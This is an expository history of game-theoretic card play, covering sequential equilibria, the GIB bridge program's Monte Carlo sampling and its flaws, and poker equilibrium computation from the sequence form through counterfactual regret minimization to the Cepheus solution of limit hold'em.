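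*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) built a general definition on similar ideas. A sequential equilibrium specifies beliefs as well as strategies, and Bonanno (2010) summarises the two conditions it must meet. Sequential rationality requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every information set onward, given the beliefs there, even at information sets that the strategies never reach. Consistency requires the beliefs to be the limit of those that Bayes' rule produces for a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies.

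In Ponssard's game, consistency alone would allow any belief about the player's card after a raise of 1, because mistakes with the high card and mistakes with the low card can become rare at different rates, and the limiting belief depends on their ratio. The equilibrium conditions exclude every belief except a 2/3 probability of the high card. If the opponent thought the high card less likely than that, calling every time would be best, and a player with the high card could earn 2 by raising by 1, instead of 5/3. If the opponent thought it more likely, folding every time would be best, and a player with the low card could earn 1 with the same raise, instead of nothing.

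Some consistent beliefs cannot be explained by any single conjecture about the other players' strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, disproving an earlier claim by Kreps and Wilson.

A Nash equilibrium without these conditions can include absurd play. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game in which one player may offer another $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled pack is the ace of spades. The first player should never make the offer, so any answer to it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. A standard equilibrium algorithm returned a strategy that always answers "yes", which is wrong 51 times in 52. In a sequential equilibrium the second player must answer "no", because the first player hasn't seen the card either and so the offer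 gives no evidence about it.

Opponents of card-playing programs make mistakes. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a program at least the value of the game, but the program may then lose what it gained from an opponent's mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen showed how to compute a sequential equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time.

Even a sequential equilibrium can include poor play. In a version of Kuhn poker that also allows a raise, the standard algorithm produced a strategy that checks with the best card and then only calls if the opponent bets. Raising could not lose, but it gains nothing over calling if the opponent never calls a raise. Miltersen and Sørensen's algorithm rules out such play by also requiring that no other strategy do at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

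### From repeated rounds to a single deal

The arithmetic of splitting applies to any deal of cards. If the opponents know a player's strategy, the player cannot make them overestimate a hand on average. A bid that makes a strong hand seem more likely must be balanced by other bids that make it seem less likely. The player can still choose how to divide the opponents' beliefs and which of their decisions to influence.

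The long-run theorem is harder to apply because it requires the same hidden state and payoffs in every round. Poker players receive new cards for each hand, and although bridge and Skat players keep theirs for a whole deal, each trick removes some cards and changes the value of the rest. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe the choice in repeated games as exploiting information now or preserving an advantage for later. Near the end of a deal, players have little advantage left to preserve, as in the last round of the prize game. A player's habits, such as a defender's tendency to play the queen from queen-jack, may be a closer match for the theorem's hidden state because they stay the same when the cards change.

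A finite number of early rounds also has no effect on a long-run average, so the informed player can use some of them for signalling without lowering the final payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied other payoffs that depend only on the long run. Under these payoffs, the informed player can still secure cav u, but the opponent cannot always prevent a higher result. In a card game, the early tricks count as much as the later ones, so a player who gives up a trick to send a signal may never make up the loss.

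In most card games, both sides have secrets. Aumann and Maschler also studied this case. Renault gives an example in which one player can guarantee a payoff of at most −1/4, while the other can guarantee only that this payoff won't exceed 0, so the infinitely repeated game has no value. Each player would prefer to see what the other reveals before revealing anything. Any version with a fixed number of rounds does have a value, by the minimax theorem. In their model, the two secrets are independent, but a poker player who holds the king knows that the opponent doesn't have it.

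Card players can also sometimes use information without revealing it. When both players see every move, choosing differently in different states always reveals something about the state. Sorin notes that this need not happen when players receive only partial signals about each other's moves, and that the baseline u must then allow any strategy that reveals nothing, even one that uses the secret. When a Skat soloist discards two cards face down, the choice depends on the whole hand, but the defenders learn nothing from it until later play provides some evidence.

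Secrecy has no value of its own in these models, because the function u and its concave hull depend only on payments. The benefit of being able to hide a state is cav u(p) minus what the player would average if the opponent always knew the state. At even odds this is 1/4 in the prize game, zero in the penalty game, 1 in the three-column game and 1/3 in Ponssard's card game. A leak hurts a player only if it lets the opponent choose a better reply, so a player should conceal a hand only as far as doing so improves the expected result. Some programs of the 2020s instead subtract an explicit penalty for leaked information.

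## Bridge programs that deal the unseen cards at random, 1989–2001

A bridge deal is far too large for the exact calculations of Kuhn or Ponssard, and bridge programmers of the early 1990s did not attempt them. Most wrote rules that recognised standard situations, such as a finesse, which wins if a particular defender holds a missing card, or a squeeze, which forces a defender to throw away a useful card. The world champion Bob Hamman said in 1994 that the programs "would have to improve to be hopeless", and Smith, Nau and Throop reported in *A Planning Approach to Declarer Play in Contract Bridge* (1996) that a reasonably advanced novice could beat most of them.

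A few programs already guessed the hidden hands. Alpha Bridge assumed positions for the opponents' cards and searched five tricks ahead, but came last at the 1992 Computer Olympiad. The commercial program Bridge Baron dealt several random layouts and searched each one to the end, which was feasible only late in a deal. Smith and colleagues' program, Tignum 2, considered only plays that belonged to a recognised plan. Over 5,000 deals, it beat the strongest commercial program 1,394 to 1,302, with the rest tied.

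Hamman's remark appears in *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001), an account of the program that changed the field. Matthew Ginsberg, a computer scientist at the University of Oregon, introduced GIB in 1998. He estimated that Tignum-style planning had improved Bridge Baron by about a third of an IMP (International Match Point) per deal. An expert is about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than an average club player, and the programs before GIB were slightly worse than that player.

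### Dealing and solving

In a 1989 paper called "The Million Pound Bridge Program", David Levy proposed dealing the unseen cards at random and solving each deal with all the hands visible. GIB was the first competitive program to use this method. Researchers now call it perfect information Monte Carlo, or PIMC. To choose a card, a PIMC program takes three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random to build a set D of complete deals that fit the bidding and the play so far.
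2. For each legal card m and each deal d in D, play m in d and use an open-card solver to find the score s(m, d) that follows if everyone then plays perfectly with all the hands visible.
3. Play the card with the largest total, Σ s(m, d), over all the deals in D.

GIB normally used 50 deals, so it had to solve 500 positions to choose between ten cards, which required a fast solver. A player has about four legal cards at each turn on average, which gives more than 10^30 ways to play a full deal. Conventional search programs generally could not solve a full deal.

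Ginsberg's solver stored results for whole groups of positions, a technique he called partition search. If it proved that only the ace, king and queen of spades won tricks by their rank, it recorded the result for every position with the same pattern, whatever the smaller spades were. With partition search, the solver examined an average of 18,000 positions for a full deal and took about a second.

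### Fitting the deals to the evidence

A PIMC program draws all its inferences about hidden cards when it builds the set of deals. GIB first turned the auction into limits on each hand, such as how many cards it could have in a suit, and dealt hands within those limits. It then ran its own bidding module on each deal and kept only the deals where the module made the same bids as the players.

In terms of Bayes' rule, this filter sets σ(a | w), the probability of a player's action in a given world, to 1 for the deals it keeps and 0 for the rest. It works only if the program models the opponents' bidding methods correctly. GIB used a database of about 3,000 hand-written rules, and an opponent who bid differently could hold a hand that GIB never dealt. Skat programs later learned these probabilities from records of play.

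GIB could not filter the card play in the same way, because it would have had to run its whole card-playing routine again for every past decision in every deal. It used the open-card results it already had. Suppose GIB leads a five and West, the next player, does not play the king. GIB's analysis shows that in 80 per cent of the deals where West has the king, West should have played it. If West never makes that mistake, and always keeps the king back in the other 20 per cent, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 1, or 1 to 5. Starting from an even chance,

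P(West has the king | West does not play it) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

Ginsberg's paper puts the odds against the king at 4 to 1 (a probability of 1/5), but Bayes' rule gives 5 to 1 (1/6). GIB also adjusted the probabilities for any signals between the defenders. It then gave each deal d a weight w_d and chose the card m with the largest Σ w_d s(m, d).

The 80 per cent comes from an analysis in which West can see every card. A real West may misjudge the position or keep the king back to mislead declarer. If West keeps the king back half the time, the correct probability is 1/3, twice GIB's estimate.

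GIB also missed some inferences that a good player would draw. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a contract that fails if declarer loses more than one trick. West wins with the ace of diamonds and then leads a small club. Declarer can infer that West does not have the queen of clubs, because leading away from it would risk giving declarer the contract. GIB nevertheless finessed against West for the queen.

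### How well GIB played

Ginsberg tested GIB on 180 problems from Bridge Master, a program by the Canadian international Fred Gitelman. When a player chooses a poor line, Bridge Master moves the defenders' cards if necessary so that the line fails. Ginsberg reported that GIB solved 100 problems and Bridge Baron 33, although his figures for Bridge Baron at the five levels of difficulty add up to 31. GIB solved more problems at the fourth level than at the third, because the harder deals often depend on complicated endings that an open-card solver handles well. It failed most often when declarer had to combine several chances. It solved another 16 problems when given more time, samples of 100 deals and hand-written explanations of the opponents' bids.

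At the 1998 world championships in France, GIB entered a card-play contest with a field of 34 leading players. Each contestant faced twelve difficult problems over two days. GIB, which used samples of 500 deals, led at halfway and finished twelfth. The contest did not test bidding, and its slight penalty for slow play helped the program.

There is less evidence about GIB's strength at the whole game. It lost a 14-deal match to the world champions Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by 6.4 IMPs. The standard deviation is about 5.5 IMPs for a single deal and about 20 for 14 deals, so the result is little evidence of who was better. On OKBridge, an internet club with about 15,000 members, early versions reached only an average rating. GIB was clearly stronger than other programs, and it won the final of the 2000 computer championship by 101 IMPs over 58 deals. Its competitors soon switched to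 similar methods.

### Strategy fusion

Ian Frank and David Basin argued that sampling could not produce the best play, however many deals a program examined. In *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), they traced the failure to two errors, now known as strategy fusion and non-locality. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their critique in 1998.

Strategy fusion is the error of assuming that a player can play differently in worlds they cannot tell apart. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with a small game tree. The player does not know which of two equally likely worlds is real. They first go either right, which ends the game, or left, which leads to a choice between moves a and b.

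| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | wins | wins | 100% |
| Go left, then play a | wins | loses | 50% |
| Go left, then play b | loses | wins | 50% |

The player should go right. PIMC solves each world separately, finding that *a* is the best continuation in world 1 and *b* in world 2, so it scores the left move as a win in both. Right gets the same score, so PIMC may choose either. More samples do not help, because PIMC still solves each one separately.

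The error does not always lead to a bad move. If going right lost in both worlds, PIMC would correctly go left, but it would still overestimate the chance of winning. Long and colleagues later found that PIMC does worst in games where players can often change the result with their last few moves.

In bridge, strategy fusion often involves a missing queen. Suppose declarer holds A-9-8-6 of spades and dummy has K-J-10-7. Declarer can finesse against either defender, and takes all four spade tricks by guessing correctly who has the queen. An open-card solver always finesses the right way, so PIMC counts four tricks in every deal. If each defender is equally likely to have the queen, a declarer who guesses takes all four only half the time. As Cazenave and Ventos point out, the same error can lead a program to bid too high.

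Ginsberg described a decision of this kind with four possible lines of play:

| Line of play | Queen with West | Queen with East | PIMC's estimate | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | succeeds | fails | 50% | 50% |
| B: play East for the queen | fails | succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| C: leave the guess until later | depends on the guess | depends on the guess | 100% | 50%, if nothing more comes to light |
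| D: a line that needs no guess | succeeds | succeeds | 100% | 100% |

GIB chose at random between lines C and D. It avoided committing to A or B, but it did not account for the fact that C only postponed the guess between them, perhaps by a single card.

A PIMC program also assigns no value to gathering information, because its calculations treat every later decision as already perfect, so information couldn't improve it. With the spades above, a good declarer would play the other suits first to learn how many cards each defender has in them, and so which defender is more likely to hold the queen. PIMC may gather some information by accident when it postpones a guess, but Ginsberg noted that this is generally much less than a player could get by looking for it.

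### Non-locality and best defence

In a game with all the cards visible, the value of a position depends only on what can happen next. When some cards are hidden, it can also depend on what the opponent could have done earlier. This dependence on earlier options is called non-locality, and Long and colleagues illustrate it with another small game tree. Only the opponent knows which of two worlds is real. The opponent can end the game or let it continue, and if it continues, the program must choose a or b.

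| Opponent's move | Program's reply | Winner in world 1 | Winner in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game | none | opponent | program |
| Continue | a | program | opponent |
| Continue | b | opponent | program |

In world 1 the opponent would win at once by ending the game, so if the opponent continues, the program must be in world 2 and should play b. A PIMC program that still weights the two worlds equally gives a and b the same score and chooses between them at random. GIB's weighting of deals could in principle correct this, because continuing in world 1 would be a mistake if all the cards were visible.

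Preventing strategy fusion does not remove non-locality. Cazenave and Ventos give an example with three equally likely worlds, where a search makes declarer choose the same card in all of them. A defender who knows the real world can move to position d or position e. At d, declarer can play a card that wins only in world 1 or one that wins in worlds 2 and 3. At e, declarer can win only in world 1.

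Declarer can expect to reach d only in world 1, because in worlds 2 and 3 the defender would move to e, where declarer loses. Declarer should therefore play the card that wins in world 1, which gives a win in one world out of three. A search that settles the choice at d before considering e picks the second card, because it wins at d in two worlds out of three, and then calculates that declarer never wins.

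In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (1998), Frank, Basin and Matsubara measured how well Monte Carlo sampling worked in practice on a large set of bridge problems. It solved 66 per cent of them. Their own algorithm, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95 per cent and revealed five errors in the expert text that supplied the problems. But these problems were much smaller than full deals. Ginsberg wrote that payoff-reduction minimaxing could handle only single-suit combinations of about 13 cards, and that it took several minutes until a later version reduced the average to 0.6 seconds.

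Frank and Basin used a simplified version of bridge in which declarer sees only the usual two hands, while the defenders play as if they could see all four. They called it the best-defence model and noted that expert texts typically analyse bridge the same way. Only declarer has anything to infer, which removes much of the difficulty of hidden information. A line of play that wins a given set of deals against all-seeing defenders also wins them against defenders who see less. But the model rules out deception, because declarer cannot mislead opponents about cards they can already see.

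### No credit for concealment

PIMC evaluates play as if both sides could see all the cards. The score s(m, d) depends on the card played and the deal, but not on what the players believe. Two cards that lead to equally good positions therefore get the same score, even if one reveals the whole hand and the other reveals nothing.

The defender with the queen and jack from the restricted-choice example faces this problem. An open-card solver gives the two cards the same score, so the program's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it always plays the lower card, declarer can exploit the habit. A random tie-break would hide the holding well, but only by luck, because the scores don't favour a random tie-break over a fixed one.

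In other cases, concealment requires a play that looks worse when all the cards are visible. In Kuhn's three-card poker, a program using PIMC would never bluff with the jack. Betting it would lose 2 units in every sampled deal, because an opponent who could see the jack would always call, while checking would lose only 1. Betting the king would gain no more than checking, because an opponent who could see it would always fold. The calculation omits a benefit of bluffing, which is that if the program sometimes bet the jack, opponents would call more often when it bet the king.

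Cazenave and Ventos give an example in which PIMC may throw away declarer's king of spades. With all the cards visible, the king is useless because East can always capture it with the ace. In a real game, declarer could lead a small spade from dummy, and East, not knowing where the king was, might play low and let it win a trick.

Ginsberg acknowledged the problem in several places. He compared how often GIB and leading human declarers made mistakes that an open-card solver could detect, and found similar rates. He added that the comparison slightly favoured GIB, because human declarers often set problems that exploit the defenders' "relative lack of information", and the measure does not count this skill. He thought that deals in which such tactics matter were "definitely the exception as opposed to the rule".

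GIB used sampling for bidding too. For each candidate bid, it dealt a set of hands, used the bidding database to predict the rest of the auction and solved the final contract with the cards visible. Bridge players call this a Borel simulation, after Émile Borel. Ginsberg observed that experts often avoid bids that "convey too much information to the opponents", and admitted that this consideration "is missing from the above algorithm". The algorithm gives two auctions the same score if they reach the same contract, even if one reveals to the defenders which suit to lead.

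The bidding simulations also exploited faults in GIB's own model of the other players. Suppose the database contained a foolish reply to a bid of seven diamonds. A program that only looked up its bids would rarely be affected, because few hands call for that bid. GIB's simulations would show that seven diamonds led the opponents into a mistake, so GIB would bid it often, even though real opponents were unlikely to make that mistake. Ginsberg could not easily separate these mistaken bids from good disruptive ones, because the simulation predicted a poor result for the opponents in both cases.

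### Searching for plans that win in many deals

Ginsberg responded to strategy fusion by changing what GIB's search calculates. Experts often explain a line of play by saying which layouts they were playing for, such as those with the queen of spades in West's hand. The new search likewise gave each position a list of sets of deals. For each set, declarer has a single plan that wins on every deal in the set.

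When declarer is to play, the search joins the lists for all the possible cards, because declarer can choose any of the plans. When a defender is to play, declarer needs a plan for each possible defence, and a combined plan wins only in the deals where all of its parts win. For two defences with lists {F_i} and {G_j}, the combined list therefore contains every intersection F_i ∩ G_j. The search can then discard any set that lies inside another.

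In the four-line example, let W be the deals in which West has the queen and E the deals in which East has it. Line A has the value {W} and line B has {E}. Postponing the guess has the value {W, E}, so declarer will have to choose one set or the other. Line D has the value {W ∪ E}, a single set that contains every deal. PIMC scores the last two lines equally, but the new search ranks D higher.

The same rules handle non-locality in the three-world example. The list for position d is {{1}, {2, 3}}, and the list for position e is {{1}}. Intersecting them leaves {{1}}, so the search finds the plan that wins in world 1. It succeeds because it keeps both of declarer's options at d until it has compared them with what can happen at e.

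The exact calculation was too slow for a complete deal. GIB could generally solve endings with 32 cards left in about a minute, but each extra card increased the time about a hundredfold. Ginsberg therefore approximated the calculation using a sample of deals. The program goes through the deals in order and adds each one to a set if a single plan wins in that deal and in every deal already in the set. Ginsberg called a set with such a plan *achievable*. Each test is an ordinary win-or-lose search, which is much faster than calculating complete lists.

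The result depends on the order of the deals. Suppose a sample has one deal with the queen in West's hand and five with it in East's, and no plan wins in both kinds of deal. If the West deal comes first, the program keeps it and rejects the other five. It then moves the rejected deals towards the front, tries again, and soon finds the plan that wins in five of the six deals. Ginsberg borrowed this technique, squeaky wheel optimization, from factory scheduling, where it gives priority to the tasks that a previous schedule handled worst.

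The table compares the two versions of GIB with Bridge Baron on problems that experts had composed.

| Source of problems | Problems | Bridge Baron | GIB with PIMC | GIB with achievable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master, level 1 | 36 | 16 | 31 | 36 |
| Bridge Master, level 2 | 36 | 8 | 23 | 34 |
| Bridge Master, level 3 | 36 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Bridge Master, level 4 | 36 | 1 | 21 | 31 |
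| Bridge Master, level 5 | 36 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 1998 card-play contest | 12 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 card-play contest | 18 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

The new version solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master problems, up from 100. The largest gain was at level 3, where many problems require declarer to combine chances. In ordinary matches between the two versions, the gain was about 0.1 IMPs per deal. Ginsberg considered this significant for a program whose declarer play was already strong, but he reported a lot of noise from differences in bidding and defence. With a standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per deal, a gain of 0.1 would need about 12,000 deals to reach two standard errors. The composers of the Bridge Master problems chose them to reward careful planning, which most deals offer fewer chances to use.

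The new search still assumed that the defenders could see every card. Ginsberg argued that this was reasonable for bridge. The side with more high cards usually becomes declarer, so the defenders have fewer of them and can predict each other's hands more accurately. They can also signal to each other. In records of high-level human play, defenders made fewer mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick onwards, when mistakes were judged with all the cards visible. These arguments support the assumption as an estimate of how well defenders play, but not as a way for declarer to find plays that lead them into mistakes.

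GIB continued to use ordinary PIMC when defending. Ginsberg wrote that good defenders make it hard for their partner to make a mistake and easy for declarer to make one, which requires a program to consider what each of them knows. He tried a version that generated further samples from the other players' points of view for each sampled deal. It lost about 0.05 IMPs per deal because the extra computation left time to sample far fewer deals. He expected faster processors to make the idea worthwhile.

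Ginsberg thought his methods would also suit hearts and other trick-taking games, but he doubted they would suit poker. In *Monte Carlo Methods*, Ginsberg (2000) noted that poker depends heavily on gathering information, which PIMC gives a program no reason to do. A year later he added that poker players must exploit the fact that their opponents cannot see all the cards either, and that poker programs would probably need other approaches.

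## Computing balanced poker strategies, 1994–2015

Sampling possible deals and solving each with the cards face up worked well in bridge, because every trick exposes cards and declarer usually loses little by assuming that the defenders can see the rest. In poker, the private cards stay hidden throughout the betting, and bluffing gains nothing in a deal solved face up. Poker researchers therefore returned to the equilibrium strategies of von Neumann and Kuhn and looked for ways to compute them in much larger games. By 2015 they had solved heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, to within a margin too small to detect in a lifetime of play.

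### The sequence form and Gala

The usual way to solve a two-player game by computer was to list every deterministic strategy for each player, enter the result of each pairing in a matrix, and find the best mixed strategies by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Kuhn's three-card game needs a 27 by 64 matrix. With n cards the dimensions are 3^n by 4^n, so eight cards require 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns, although the game tree has only 505 positions.

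In 1994 Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel replaced this matrix with a much smaller one, the *sequence form*. Each row or column stands for a sequence of one player's moves, such as "check the king, then call". In the eight-card game each player has just 33 sequences. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, also credit I. V. Romanovskii, who published the representation in 1962.

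Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, explain that if the variables are the probabilities of single moves, the chance of checking the king and then calling is a product of two unknowns, which linear programming cannot handle. The sequence form gives each sequence one variable, its *realization weight*, which is the product of the player's own probabilities for the moves in it. In the Kuhn equilibrium with a = 1/6, the first player bets the king half the time, so "check the king" has weight 1/2, "check the king, then call" has weight 1/2, and "check the king, then fold" has weight 0. The weights of a sequence's continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence itself.

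If x_s and y_t are the two players' weights for sequences s and t, the first player's expected payoff is

Σ x_s A_st y_t

where A_st adds up the payoffs of the endings that s and t lead to, each multiplied by the probability of the deal. For any fixed x, a program can find the opponent's best reply by working backwards from the end of the game. Let v_I be the first player's payoff, weighted by probability, from the opponent's information set I onwards if the opponent replies as well as possible. Then for every action the opponent could take at I,

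v_I ≤ Σ_s x_s A_st + Σ v_I′

where t is the sequence that ends with this action, and the last sum covers the information sets that the opponent may reach next. These conditions are all linear, so a linear program can choose the weights x that maximise the first player's guaranteed result. The method requires *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget their own moves or anything they have seen.

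Koller and Pfeffer built the method into Gala, a system that reads a short description of a game's rules, generates the tree and computes optimal strategies. Solving the linear program for the largest poker game they tried took less than ten seconds. In the solution for eight-card Kuhn poker, the first player often bets with the lowest card, somewhat less often with the second-lowest, never with the middle cards and more often with the high cards. Gala produced this pattern without being programmed to bluff, and von Neumann had earlier found the same pattern by hand.

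Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would completely solve full-scale poker. They suggested grouping the possible deals and solving the resulting smaller game.

### Grouping similar hands

In heads-up limit hold'em, two forced bets called blinds start each hand, and each betting round allows at most four bets or raises of a fixed size. The game has almost 10^18 positions. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) represented it with several linked models of about 10^7 positions each, a kind of simplification called *abstraction*. The paper's most powerful abstraction technique was to sort hands into six or seven "buckets" per player. The solver used only each player's bucket and the probability of moving to another bucket when the next community card appeared.

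Most buckets contained hands of similar strength, but one held weak hands that could become very strong, such as four cards to a flush. Most of the bluffs in the solution came from this bucket, which the program sometimes played like its strongest hands. If the opponent didn't fold, the next card could still make the bluffing hand strong.

One of these programs, PsOpti1, played just over 7,000 hands against Gautam Rao, then the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online poker room. Rao finished ahead by about 0.05 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds), a margin well within the range of luck. He lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, then recovered by playing less aggressively. The program did not model its opponents, although one experienced player complained after losing a 1,000-hand match that "the bot has me figured out now".

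Billings and colleagues thought that a strong player who understood the program's design could eventually win at least 0.20 small bets per hand. They also thought its weaknesses were hard to discover during play because its mixture of tactics created a "cloud of confusion".

Abstraction itself causes those weaknesses. A Kuhn poker program that put the queen and king in one bucket would have to call a bet equally often with both. If it always called, an opponent could always bet with the king, never bluff, and win 2 each time the program called with the queen. If it sometimes folded, it would sometimes fold the king, the best card in the pack. The strategy may be an equilibrium of the simplified game, but that protects it only against opponents who use the same buckets.

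*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed in a toy game that a finer abstraction, with smaller buckets, does not guarantee a less exploitable strategy. Nobody could test this in real hold'em until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster way to measure exploitability. Visiting every position would have taken ten years at three billion positions a second. The new program instead followed only the bets and community cards, which are public, and evaluated all of a player's possible hands together at each point.

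Researchers measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies. Finer abstractions generally produced less exploitable strategies in hold'em, but those strategies did not always do better in tournaments.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Linear programming limited how fine an abstraction could be, because its memory needs grew roughly with the square of the number of information sets. In 2007 a group at the University of Alberta introduced *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), whose memory needs grow only linearly. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, describes how two copies of the algorithm play each other repeatedly and adjust their strategies after every iteration.

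Regret measures how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, against the strategies the opponent actually used. CFR divides this total into separate regrets for each information set. Let σ be both players' current strategies. The *counterfactual value* of an information set I for player i is

u_i(σ, I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z) × u_i(z) / π₋ᵢ(I)

The sum runs over every game state h in I and every ending z that can follow it. π(h, z) is the probability of going from h to z, and u_i(z) is player i's payoff at z. π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent would produce h if player i always chose the actions leading to it, and π₋ᵢ(I) is the sum of these probabilities over all states in I. Leaving player i's own probabilities out of π₋ᵢ lets the algorithm keep evaluating options that the player currently avoids.

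After T iterations, the average regret for not having chosen action a at I is

R^T(I, a) = (1/T) × Σ π₋ᵢ(I) × [u_i(σ with a at I, I) − u_i(σ, I)]

with one term for each iteration. CFR then chooses the next strategy by *regret matching*. It ignores negative regrets and plays each action with probability

R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

where R⁺ is the regret or zero, whichever is larger, and the sum covers all actions b at I. If no regret is positive, it gives every action the same probability. The rule comes from Blackwell's theorem, which Aumann and Maschler had also used. One iteration of CFR has four steps:

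1. Go through the game tree with both players' current strategies and calculate the counterfactual value of every action at every information set.
2. Add the difference between each action's value and the current strategy's value, weighted by π₋ᵢ(I), to that action's running regret.
3. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead to I.
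4. Use regret matching to set the strategy for the next iteration.

The average strategy is the one that approaches equilibrium. Weighting it by the player's own choices has the same effect as averaging the realization weights of the sequence form. The expected payoff of the average strategy therefore equals the average of the payoffs.

If both players' average overall regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. Let w be the first player's average result over the iterations. Because both regrets are at most ε, no strategy would earn the first player more than w + ε against the second player's average strategy, and no strategy would let the second player hold the first player's average strategy below w − ε. When both players use their average strategies, the first player's expected result is therefore between w − ε and w + ε, so neither player can gain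 more than 2ε by switching.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, which gives

R^T ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, N is the player's number of information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, so the bound is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take about 11.5 million iterations.

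In practice CFR converges much faster. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hold'em hands into ten buckets in each round, which left 1.65 × 10^12 positions and 57 million information sets. They sampled the cards in each iteration and updated only the 6,378 information sets that could occur with those cards. After 200 million iterations the algorithm had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet the strategy was exploitable by less than 0.013 small bets per hand within the simplified game. After two billion iterations, which took four processors less than 14 days, this fell to 0.0022.

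### Three iterations with a jack

The first player's opening decision with a jack in Kuhn poker shows how the strategy changes. In iteration 1, every action at every information set has probability 1/2. A bet with the jack wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, averaging −0.5. A check loses 1 if the opponent also checks, and 1.5 on average if the opponent bets, since the first player then folds half the time and calls half the time. The check is therefore worth −1.25. Choosing each action half the time averages −0.875. The regret for each action is its value minus this average, which is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking.

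The table shows this decision while every other information set in the game updates in the same way. It lists running totals instead of averages and omits the factor of 1/3 for being dealt the jack, since neither change affects the proportions.

| Iteration | Probability of betting the jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Value of current strategy | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
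|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −2 | −1 | −1.375 | −0.25 | 1 |

After iteration 1, only betting has positive regret, so the first player always bluffs in iteration 2. But the second player has also updated and now calls every bet with a queen or king. The bluff loses 2, while checking and folding would have lost only 1. The total regrets become 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, so regret matching gives a bluffing probability of 0.375. After iteration 3, the total for betting is negative, and the first player stops bluffing.

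Averaging these four strategies, including the zero for iteration 4, gives a bluffing rate of about 0.47, still above the equilibrium maximum of 1/3. The current rate cannot stay at zero, because once the first player stops betting jacks, every bet comes from a better card and the second player gains by folding the queen. When the second player calls with the queen less than a third of the time, betting the jack becomes better than checking it, and the first player's regret for not bluffing begins to grow.

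### From CFR to CFR+

The second player's queen shows why plain CFR can be slow to react. In the first three iterations, the first player bluffs so often that folding the queen to a bet builds up a total regret of −1.44. In iteration 4 the first player no longer bets the jack, and the regret for folding the queen rises by 0.17, but only to −1.27. At that rate, the second player would need about eight more iterations before folding any queens.

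CFR+, a variant by Oskari Tammelin, replaces every negative total with zero after each iteration. If the same game starts again under this rule, by iteration 4 the first player never bets the jack and bets the king only one time in nine, so folding the queen gains only 0.06 in that iteration. But because folding's total now starts from zero instead of −1.44, it rises to 0.06, against 0.25 for calling, and the second player folds 18 per cent of queens in iteration 5.

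CFR+ also updates the whole game tree in each iteration, whereas earlier versions for large games usually sampled part of it. In poker, its current strategies approached equilibrium without averaging, so the hold'em program did not need to store an average. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved that the method is sound and partly explained its speed with a bound on regret against strategies that change over time.

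### Cepheus and the solution of limit hold'em

The Alberta group used CFR+ to compute Cepheus, a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, without abstracting the cards or bets. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after treating equivalent suits as the same. Tammelin and colleagues note that storing the necessary numbers in the obvious way would have taken 262 terabytes. The group rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them by a factor of about 13, which reduced the total to under 11 terabytes.

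They divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread them over a cluster of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took about an hour. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days and used 900 years of processor time.

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. The computation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under optimal play.

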